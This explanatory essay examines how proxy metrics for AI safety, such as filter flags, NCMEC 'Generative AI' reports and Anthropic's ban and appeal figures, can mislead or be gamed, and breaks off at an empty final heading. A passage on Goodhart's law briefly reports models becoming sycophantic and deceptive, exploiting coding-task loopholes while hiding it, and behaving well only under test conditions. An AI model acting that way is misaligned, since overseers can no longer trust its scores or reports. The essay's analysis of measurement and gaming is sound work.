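# Whether proxy metrics for AI safety interventions can be gamed, and how to detect it

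## What a proxy metric is and how it can mislead

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of something hard to measure. Schools use test scores in place of learning, and governments use gross domestic product in place of welfare. In AI safety, companies, online platforms and regulators want to know how much harm people do with AI systems and how much the systems do by themselves. Nobody can observe that directly across millions of conversations, so they count banned accounts, child-abuse reports marked "Generative AI", blocked attacks or points gained on a test. These counts are quick and easy to collect, but they can improve without any reduction in harm.

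### The basic terms

Suppose a company runs a chatbot, and some users ask it to write scam messages. The company adds a filter, a second program that reads each conversation, flags the ones that look like scam-writing and makes the chatbot refuse. The filter is the *intervention*, a step meant to reduce a harmful behaviour, and scam-writing is the *target behaviour*. The company has no direct count of scam-writing, so every month it publishes the number of flagged conversations as a proxy metric. The metric's *measurement validity* is how well it measures what the company says it measures.

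*Prevalence* is the share of all conversations that are scam-writing, whether or not the filter catches them. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of medical tests that apply equally to the filter. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the test detects a true case, here the share of scam conversations that the filter flags. *Specificity* is the probability that the test correctly clears a non-case, here the share of harmless conversations that the filter doesn't flag.

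Users can respond to the filter in two ways that the monthly number will not show. *Evasion* is continuing the behaviour in a form the filter misses, such as asking for "a friendly reminder from a bank". *Displacement* is moving the behaviour to another account, product or company where nobody counts it.

Prevalence can be measured in different units, so anyone comparing two prevalence figures has to check the unit of each first. Meta defines prevalence as the estimated percentage of content views that are of rule-breaking content, so a post seen a million times counts a million times as much as a post seen once. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives one estimate per user and another per message. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages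 contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

### One count with two explanations

The number of flags follows from the quantities just defined. With N conversations,

flags = N × [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The first product in the brackets is the share of conversations that are violations and get caught. The second is the share that are harmless but get flagged. Edwards and colleagues derive the same expression for the share of people who test positive for a disease.

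Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations a month with a violation prevalence of 0.5%, and its filter has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The filter catches 4,000 of the 5,000 violations and wrongly flags 995 of the 995,000 harmless conversations, for a total of 4,995 flags. The next month, the number of flags drops to about 3,000. One possible reason is that half of the scam-writing has stopped. Another is that none of it has stopped, but users have learned to word their requests so that the filter catches only 40% of them.

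| | Starting point | Prevalence halves | Users evade, sensitivity halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Violations flagged | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 995 | about 998 | 995 |
| Total flags | 4,995 | about 2,998 | 2,995 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 500 | 3,000 |

The two totals differ by about three flags, while chance alone would move a count of this size by about fifty from month to month. The bottom row differs by a factor of six. In the first case, the intervention has worked and the filter lets 500 scams through. In the second, it lets 3,000 through, three times as many as before the apparent improvement in the count.

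Having people read every flagged conversation would not distinguish the two explanations either, because about two thirds would be real violations in both cases. The difference lies in the conversations that the filter passed, so a sample of unflagged traffic would be much more informative than another month of flag counts.

The other terms in the formula can also change the count. If specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, false alarms double and the total rises from 4,995 to 5,990, even if users' behaviour stays the same. This matters more when the behaviour is rarer. At a prevalence of 0.05%, OpenAI's figure for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, the same filter would catch 400 real cases per million and raise about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick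 ones. It warns that for such rare events, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably.

A flag count can therefore track the trend in prevalence only while traffic, sensitivity and specificity stay constant. Epidemiologists work under the same restriction. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, uses a standard correction for imperfect tests that is unbiased in large samples if the test's characteristics stay constant. This assumption is weaker for a filter than for a virus test because people who want to get past a filter study it, and it is weakest where the stakes are highest.

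On its *Content actioned* page, Meta warns that its count of removed or restricted items can mislead. It imagines a cyberattack in which spammers post the same malicious link 10 million times. Meta's systems find the link and remove all 10 million posts. The count spikes, mostly because the spammers chose an unsophisticated attack that was easy to detect. Afterwards the count may fall sharply even if detection improves.

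A fall in removals is just as hard to interpret. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, after Meta cut back its proactive enforcement, it acted on only 3.4 million Facebook posts for hateful content, the lowest figure since 2018, while the prevalence of violent content and of harassment rose. Hateful content is a different category from those two, so the figures don't cleanly compare a count with the harm behind it, but they do show a removal count falling because the company looked less.

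### Gaming, measurement error and the parties involved

*Gaming* means improving a proxy metric without the improvement in the target behaviour that people infer from it. Gaming can be unintentional. A scammer who rewords a request wants the scam written and has probably never heard of the company's monthly figure, but the rewording still lowers that figure.

Measurement error is more ordinary than gaming. A filter with 80% sensitivity misses a fifth of the violations every month, and, as Meta acknowledges of its own samples, human reviewers sometimes label a violation as harmless or the reverse. Such errors make a metric's level wrong but often leave its trend right. When prevalence halves in the example above, so does the number of violations caught. In gaming, the error responds to pressure to improve the metric and makes the results look better than they are.

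Changes of definition fall between the two. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, a public log of changes to its statistics, records that during the COVID-19 pandemic Meta was short of reviewers and could not always offer users an appeal, so it let them register disagreement instead. From early 2020 to early 2022, it left those cases out of its count of appeals. A fall in the count over that period would therefore have been weak evidence that users had come to accept Meta's decisions. Meta disclosed the rule, so it would be unfair to call this gaming, but the term would fit an organisation that made the same change without disclosing it and then advertised the fall.

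The users whom an intervention polices have the most obvious motive to defeat it. They can reword their requests or return under another name. Reuters journalists found that buying most advertisements on Meta's platforms takes only a user account, and that a banned advertiser can open a new one (Carrier Management, 2025). The number of bans may therefore overstate the number of fraudsters banned, because the same person can be banned repeatedly.

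A model in training can game a metric without any motive. Training repeatedly adjusts the model towards outputs that score better, and if the score has a flaw, some of those adjustments will exploit it. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, gives the example of chatbots that learn from human approval and become sycophantic and deceptive because users like such answers. It also cites work in which language models exploited loopholes in coding and problem-solving tasks and obscured that they were doing so. When the score comes from a safety test, the model may learn to behave well only under the test's conditions.

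The organisation that reports the number can also game it, and it has the best access. Internal Meta documents reviewed by Reuters describe a case in Japan, where regulators judged Meta's efforts against scam advertisements by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms. Meta feared a rule that would force it to verify every advertiser, so its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. They called what they were managing "prevalence perception". One memo reported that the searches had found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule.

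A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this is not misleading because the company removes the advertisements from its platforms, not only from the library. He also pointed to a 50% fall in user reports of scams over the past year. Each deletion did remove a real scam, but the regulators were using the searches as a sample of all advertisements. Once Meta had removed scams from the results for the terms regulators were likely to search, those results no longer represented the advertisements that nobody searched for.

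Carrier Management also describes the clearest case of displacement. Taiwan forced Meta to verify advertisers, and the Taiwanese digital ministry reports that stricter rules cut the rate of investment-scam advertisements by 96%. Meta's own experiments found that its algorithms then showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries. One document described the revenue as "rerouted", and the harm moved with it. The 96% figure may be accurate for Taiwan, but it overstates how much fraud the rules prevented worldwide by the amount that moved abroad.

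### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control the outcome. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) quotes Marilyn Strathern's later and better-known paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea first. He emphasized corruption, arguing that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more people will try to distort it.

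These formulations run together several mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. The metric equals the goal plus a random error, so choosing the highest scores selects for large errors as well as real merit. A company that tests twenty filters and deploys the top scorer has partly selected for luck, and the filter will probably do worse in service than in the test. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, nonetheless calls it the easiest of the four types to correct for, since someone who knows roughly how noisy the metric is can discount high scores accordingly. The two views are compatible because the discount corrects the expectation but doesn't remove the noise.

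*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range where anyone has observed the link between metric and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they can withstand. In AI safety, a model might be trained so hard to lower a harm classifier's score that it produces text unlike anything the classifier learned from, and a low score is then no evidence that the text is harmless. This is harder to anticipate than noise because ordinary behaviour doesn't show that the link will fail.

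*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes because a metric correlates with a goal, but the metric does not cause the goal. The intervention may change a common cause of both, a link in the causal chain between them, or the metric itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which long answers tend to be good because informative answers are long. A model rewarded for length then writes longer answers that are no better. In safety, careful answers often contain a warning, and a model that learns to add warnings may still give the same dangerous instructions.

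*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For example, scammers who learn which phrases trigger a filter ask for the same message without them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this case, where the opponent had its goals from the start, from "cobra effects", where the incentive creates the problem. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. Similarly, a safety team whose bonus depends on a falling flag count could earn it by making the filter less strict. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a metric, and cautioned that their results might not hold for models that could. Later findings that Neth cites suggest this caution was justified.

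The distinction matters in practice because more test data will reduce regressional error but do very little against an opponent who reads the test.

### When an imperfect proxy is still useful

An imperfect metric can still be useful. In a simple model from Neth, the world has two good features, and its total value is their sum. Limited resources force a trade-off between them, and the proxy measures only the first. If someone starts with 3 units of each and pushes the proxy as far as it will go, they end up with about 4.25 units of the first and none of the second, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If they start with 2 units of each, they reach the same end point, but the total rises from 4 to about 4.25. Pushing a proxy to the limit does harm if some unmeasured feature is so valuable that losing it leaves things worse than they were at the start. Short of the limit, a proxy can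 be "locally valid", meaning that near the starting point, improving the proxy also improves the goal.

How often large errors occur also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the proxy as the goal plus an error and examines how the goal changes as one selects ever higher values of the proxy. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, so that extreme values are very rare, and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising. If the error is also independent of the goal and has half its variance, the expected goal rises about two thirds as fast as the proxy. The correlation between goal and proxy among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, but the expected goal still rises, which the paper calls "benign".

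The result changes when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are uncommon but not negligible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors go together with low values of the goal, and selecting on the proxy drives the goal down to its minimum. Their model contains no opponent, but evasion plausibly creates the same link, since the users with the worst intentions have the most reason to hide them. They also note that in practice people can observe neither the goal nor the error, so nobody can directly check which case applies.

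Manheim suggests several ways for designers to make a metric last longer. They can use it to set a minimum standard without rewarding anyone for maximising it, keep its details from those being measured, combine it with several measures that have different weaknesses, and imagine beforehand how they would cheat. Each remedy has a drawback. Secrecy wears off with repeated use and looks unfair, a minimum standard tends to become a target, and extra metrics add little if the same trick defeats them all.

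The most general advice is to stop optimizing the proxy when the goal starts to suffer. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) measure gaming in a similar way, by training a system on a proxy, recording the true reward along the way, and calculating how far it ends below its peak. They can do this because they know the true reward in their experiments. Outside the laboratory, as Neth concedes, it is often hard to tell whether the goal is getting better or worse, its decline may come late, and even an obvious decline may have a cause unrelated to the metric.

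## Child-abuse reports marked "Generative AI"

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit established by Congress, receives tips about the sexual exploitation of children through its CyberTipline and passes them to law enforcement. Since 2023, NCMEC has counted the reports that have some connection to generative AI. Journalists and senators have used this count as a proxy metric for how much abuse material people make with AI. In 2025 the count rose more than twentyfold, mostly because one company was searching its own training data.

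### How a report reaches the CyberTipline

Federal law requires US companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking that they become aware of on their services. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total. The law doesn't specify what a report must contain, so a company can leave out the suspect's location or even the file.

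Many companies look for known abuse images by *hashing*. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the company compares it with the codes of images that NCMEC's analysts have already confirmed as abuse material. ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting*, the manual for an open-source moderation tool, describes the usual sequence. The tool computes a "perceptual" hash of each image, checks it against NCMEC's list and sends any match to a human reviewer, who labels the file and submits the report. A perceptual hash depends on how an image looks, so a resized copy gets nearly the same code as the original. The company therefore has to choose how close two codes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

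One of the labels is a yes/no box for generative AI. NCMEC's technical documentation reserves it for files that the company believes to be AI-generated. In practice, as Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains, companies tick it for several different things:

- an abuse image that someone made with AI;
- a text prompt asking for such an image;
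- an attempt to upload a known image of a real child as part of a prompt;
- a known image of a real child that turned up in data collected to train a model.

A company can explain in a free-text field which of these it means, but in many automated reports the field is uninformative. Pfefferkorn's team discussed the ambiguity with NCMEC in February 2025, several months before the count became news.

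### The count and what it contained

NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The first figure is a poor baseline because NCMEC added the "Generative AI" box to its form only in October 2023. In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported a count of 485,000 for the first half of that year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives more than 1.5 million for all of 2025. Of these, 1.1 million came from an account called Amazon AI Services and "contained no actionable information".

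Amazon first explained its reports in January 2026, when it told Bloomberg that none of them concerned AI-generated material. According to the Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), an automatic tool had compared training data from outside sources with a database of known abuse images of real victims. Amazon removed the matches before training its models and reported them. If this account is right, at least 78% of the half-year total involved no AI-generated abuse material. Amazon also said that it had set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced a high percentage of false positives.

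Amazon's staff then checked the reports by hand. In an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports were confirmed abuse material. It retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) as false positives. Readers had first thought the reports were of AI-generated images and then, after January, of photographs of real abuse, but according to Amazon's review, nearly all of them were of neither.

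Because abuse material is so rare in web data, even an accurate scanner could have produced this result. Amazon says in its transparency report that it scanned "billions" of files. If that means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged no more than about 0.055% of the harmless ones, which is a specificity above 99.9%, even though only one flag in 251 was correct. The review covered only flagged files, so it doesn't measure how much the scanner missed.

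An early version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a web page with yearly statistics, divided the 2025 reports by content. A later version has a much smaller total.

| 2025 reports with a connection to generative AI | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | not listed |
| Abuse material that companies identified in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
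| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, with no text prompt | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| Connection to AI, but unclear how it was used | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Total given | 1.5 million | 400,000+ |

NCMEC gives no reason for the revision, but the total fell by about the number of reports that Amazon retracted. The revision cut the 2025 count by nearly three quarters, although the amount of actual child abuse had not changed.

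The 2024 figure may have the same problem. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year. If NCMEC counted them all as AI-related, they make up 46% of the 67,000 total, which NCMEC has not revised. The increase from 2024 to 2025 would then be about elevenfold with Amazon's account removed from both years. It is sixfold from the published 2024 total to the revised 2025 total, and twenty-two-fold on the figures NCMEC first published.

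The remaining categories also need careful interpretation. NCMEC's annual report says that 182,000 reports outside Amazon's involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made abuse material. That total combines the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 reports in the table. The 145,000 reports cover users who gave an AI tool an abuse file without any text. NCMEC describes these users in one place as using AI to "engage or alter" the file, and in another as using it to "alter or manipulate" the file. Someone who uploads a real abuse photograph to a chatbot and types nothing commits a serious crime and fits the first description, but not necessarily the second, since the upload need not produce a new image.

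The "Generative AI" box vastly overstated the amount of AI-generated material in Amazon's reports, but elsewhere companies left most such material unmarked. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had labelled just over 11,000. Even if every company label was correct, the companies had marked only about 7% of the files that NCMEC identified.

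### How the misreading spread

The *New York Times* headlined its July 2025 article "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Pfefferkorn found the same interpretation in later news coverage and in a press release for a Senate bill. NCMEC worded its blog post more carefully but called the increase "alarming" and didn't explain what the "Generative AI" box could mean. In December, Coffren (2025), who heads NCMEC's division for exploited children, told a Senate committee that NCMEC had released its half-year figures to warn the public of "dramatic increases" in several crimes, including the use of generative AI to exploit children.

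The misreading continued after Amazon's explanation. A day after the Bloomberg investigation, MediaPost still described the 485,000 reports as AI-generated material. In March, Grassley (2026) wrote to NCMEC that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing" and cited a slightly different half-year figure, 440,419. His last question refers to the Bloomberg investigation, which had already explained most of that number.

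Two reporters uncovered the error by asking the largest filer what it was counting. There was good reason to ask earlier, because that company had filed 78% of the half-year total and its AI account had gone from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day. The reports also contained almost nothing an investigator could use. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they included neither the file nor its hash.

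Amazon and NCMEC each attributed much of the problem to the limited information they had. Amazon said it lacked the information needed for an actionable report because of how it obtained the data, and told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that even a better form would depend on what companies choose to enter, and that it had learned of the false positives only that week or the week before. Pfefferkorn faults NCMEC because it designs the form and knew the box was ambiguous, and Amazon because it could have explained its reports in a few sentences at the start.

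But Pfefferkorn's correction probably goes too far. She concluded in January that reports of AI-generated abuse material are "very low-volume", partly because Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Two months later, NCMEC published a breakdown with hundreds of thousands of AI-related reports from other sources. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the half-year total was useless as a measure of AI-generated material, but it doesn't establish that there was little such material.

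### Over-reporting and gaming

According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, Pfefferkorn and her colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would over-report out of caution, because missing something can bring criminal penalties and damage their reputation. A false report carries much less risk for the company, and most of the burden falls on NCMEC and the police, who have to sort through it.

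Over-reporting can make a company look worse or better, depending on whether people take the count to measure harm or diligence. Amazon's 1.1 million reports made its AI products look dangerous, but they could also have made the company look exceptionally careful. In a letter to Grassley, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC complained that many companies advertise how many reports they file without disclosing that millions lack basic information. A company that wanted to look diligent could raise its count by loosening its matching threshold.

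There is no evidence that Amazon did this for appearances, and the publicity did not help the company. Its reports are better described as measurement error than as gaming, but they show how easily a company could game a count of reports if a regulator rewarded high numbers.

### What can move one company's count

Counts from a single company avoid mixing Amazon's reports with everyone else's, but they have other problems. OpenAI says it sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024, 75,027 in the first half of 2025 (a 79-fold increase) and 126,597 in the first half of 2026 (a 69% increase). Growth in abuse could have contributed to both increases, but so could several other changes.

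Like any count of flags, this one rises with traffic and better detection. New features can also raise it, because a chatbot that accepts images receives abuse images that a text-only version could not. The count also rises if the company starts scanning a part of the service it did not scan before.

The count also depends on what goes into one report. ROOST's tool gathers all of a user's files into a single report. Amazon Photos, a picture-storage service, reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025, so counting accounts instead of images would cut its figure by a factor of seven. Discord, a chat platform, told Grassley that it would combine its reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. Its count may therefore fall even if its users behave as before. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok,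 resubmitted all its past reports with fuller user information after NCMEC complained. If the originals stay in the total, the same incidents are counted twice.

These factors multiply. Suppose a service's users triple, each uploads three times as many images, its detector catches three times the share of abuse images, and the company switches from one report per three files to one report per file. Its report count would rise 81-fold, slightly more than OpenAI's did, with no change in the prevalence of abuse among uploads. OpenAI's increase may have had quite different causes. Dividing the count by the number of uploads would remove the first two factors. Running the old detector on a sample of new uploads would separate the third from a real increase.

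A change in the law can have a similar effect. Online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, after a 2024 law made such reports mandatory. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and says it now has a more realistic picture of the problem.

Anthropic breaks its reports down by detection method, which helps to locate the cause of a change in their number. If only hash matches rise, the company may have scanned more files or used a larger list of known images. If user reports rise too, a change in scanning is less likely to explain the whole increase. The breakdown still can't measure prevalence, because it covers only material that someone caught. Anthropic also told Bloomberg that it searches its training data but had not reported any abuse material from it. That statement rules out training data, the source of Amazon's surge, as a source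 of Anthropic's reports at least up to January 2026. Meta and Google said they make reports from their AI work distinguishable from their other reports. A similar distinction in NCMEC's published totals would have prevented most of the confusion in 2025.

### Whether NCMEC has changed the form

Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace the single box with options for describing AI's role. NCMEC answered on 30 January 2026 that it was in an early stage of a multi-year modernisation that would allow "more granular and clearer reporting". This part of the form had apparently not changed by March. Boostport generates the code for *cybertipline* (2026), a program for filing reports, from NCMEC's form definition, and the 12 March version still had one yes/no field per file for generative AI.

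NCMEC's more visible change was to add the categories in the table above to its published statistics. Companies have also changed what they send. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, NCMEC reported in August 2026 that Amazon's staff now confirm matches from the public web before filing, and that Amazon includes the source address and the file. xAI now includes any prompt the user typed to generate an image, so an investigator can see what role the AI played without relying on the "Generative AI" box.

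In June, Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus", its term for the connection it counts. He also asked for separate yearly figures for reports involving chatbots and reports involving AI-generated images. The answers would make the existing totals easier to interpret, but later totals may shift again for reasons unrelated to offenders. In August, Brooks (2026) announced in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* that Google has a new system to identify and tag AI-generated abuse material. If the system works, Google will mark more files as AI-generated even if its users don't upload more of them.

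## Counts of banned accounts and police referrals

US law requires companies to report child-abuse material, but companies mostly decide for themselves whether to publish how many users they ban or refer to the police. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes its number of bans twice a year, and OpenAI recently gave a figure for police referrals. These figures count the company's own actions, so they are not a reliable measure of how much misuse it has stopped. They also depend on the company's rules, its detectors and how often the same people come back.

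### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. The figure comes from its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. The hub also lists the number of appeals (requests from banned users for a review) and overturns (bans that Anthropic reversed). The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

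| | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturns | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.3 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Overturns per 100 appeals | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Overturns per 100 bans | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

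Anthropic gives no reason for the eightfold rise and doesn't divide the bans by cause. One possible cause is a wider set of rules. For the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) named only violations of its Usage Policy, which governs what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. A ban for doing homework with Claude in Moscow can therefore count the same as a ban for seeking help with a weapon. The new wording may explain part of the doubling in late 2025, but it can't by itself explain the much larger rise that followed, because it already applied to the late-2025 figure.

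Stricter enforcement of the same rules could have contributed. CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional ban to companies more than 50% owned from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Growth in the number of users could also have contributed, but bans don't simply follow growth. They fell by 37% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, even though CNA reports that the number of Anthropic's large accounts, those on course to bring in over $100,000 a year, rose nearly sevenfold in the year to September 2025.

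The Chinese news article *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (IT之家, 2026) suggests that many of the banned accounts were ones that black-market dealers open in bulk, and that region checks caught many others. It mentions a complaint from a user who lost an account 15 minutes after registering, before sending a message. If that is true, Anthropic bans some accounts for how they were opened, before anyone has misused them. The appeal figures fit the bulk-account explanation less well. Dealers in throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, so a wave of such bans should have reduced the number of appeals per ban, but that number hardly changed. This is only weak evidence, since dealers can automate appeals.

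Anthropic's reports on serious misuse don't supply the missing information. The company describes the cases in its latest report as its "most notable and novel" and says they "aren't typical misuse", according to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

### Why overturned bans are not an error rate

The share of appeals that succeed and the share of bans that Anthropic reverses both roughly tripled in the first half of 2026. The same figures can support opposite conclusions. IT之家 takes the 10.6% success rate to mean that appealing is nearly futile. A defender of Anthropic could argue that nearly all of the bans were correct because the company reversed only 0.37% of them.

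Neither ratio measures how many bans were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample of banned users. Suppose Anthropic's reviewers reverse every wrong ban that someone appeals, and no others. Then 42,000 wrongly banned users appealed, and the total number of wrong bans depends on how many others didn't:

- If half of all wrongly banned users appealed, 84,000 bans were wrong, or 0.7%.
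- If one in twenty appealed, 840,000 were wrong, or 7.4%.
- If they appealed exactly as often as everyone else, about 1.2 million were wrong, or 10.6%.

People with a genuine grievance probably appeal more often than spammers, which would put the true error rate below 10.6%. But the reviewers may be less accurate than assumed. IT之家 describes a paying customer whose rejection cited no specific rule, and people who don't know what they are accused of would struggle to rebut it. Each wrong ban that the reviewers uphold raises the true error rate and lowers the published one.

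European data show how strongly selection can affect such a figure. TikTok (2025) reports that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, ruled against the platforms in more than three quarters of its decisions. The two figures are compatible because the Appeals Centre sees only disputes that users take to it, and it also rules for the user when a platform fails to send the content.

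Anthropic's overturned bans grew about 25-fold while its bans grew eightfold. A larger share of bans may have been mistaken, or Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse them. The mix of bans may also have changed. A user wrongly identified as being in Russia may find it easier to prove the mistake than one wrongly accused of writing malware.

Appeals also provide no information about violators whom Anthropic missed, since only banned users can appeal. A company could improve both ratios by banning only the most blatant offenders.

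Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), a Russian trade-press article, relays the newspaper Vedomosti's reading of Anthropic's filing for a planned share sale. According to the article, 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, about $1.7–2.3 billion, came from users who resold access or used Claude from unsupported countries. Anthropic explained that finding and blocking such accounts takes time, and that they keep paying until they are blocked. The account is second-hand, covers only breaches of the access rules, and gives a share of revenue rather than of users, but it suggests that a good deal of rule-breaking continued alongside the 11.4 million bans. Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September, so its next ban count may rise even if the number of violators does not.

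### How one person becomes many bans

Like the banned advertisers on Meta's platforms, a banned chatbot user can open a new account. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the companies used the accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. Closing all of those accounts would add more than 24,000 to a count of bans, but might add only three to a count of "networks", the unit used in OpenAI's threat reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company has disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

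Re-registration also makes the trend in bans hard to interpret. Suppose 10,000 people persistently misuse a chatbot, and each opens a new account some days after every ban. Over 182 days, the number of bans depends on how quickly the company catches these people and how quickly they return.

| | Slow detection, easy return | Fast detection, easy return | Fast detection, hard return |
|---|---|---|---|
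| Days from new account to ban | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Days from ban to next account | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Bans per person | 13 | 91 | 13 |
| Total bans | 130,000 | 910,000 | 130,000 |
| Share of time with a working account | 93% | 50% | 7% |

Faster detection multiplies the bans by seven and cuts the violators' access by almost half. If the company then makes it harder for violators to return, for example by checking identity documents, the count drops back to 130,000 and access falls to 7%. The first and last columns have the same number of bans, although violators in the first have 13 times as much access.

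Account suspensions on the social network X suggest how many accounts repeated registration can produce. *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts* (de Wolfe) reports that the company gave MPs this figure, although it has only about 300 million monthly users. Most of the suspended accounts therefore can't have belonged to separate regular users. An X executive said he was "quite confident" that the remaining accounts were authentic, but the number of suspensions can't support this, because it includes only the fakes that X found. If the operators replaced each suspended account with a new one, the number of fake accounts would not have changed.

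A company's own procedures can also increase the number of bans. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that when it bans a user, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. In November 2026, it announced a 24-hour suspension for users who try to make ChatGPT produce child-abuse material, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). If these suspensions were counted as bans, the same account could be counted several times.

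### OpenAI's police referrals

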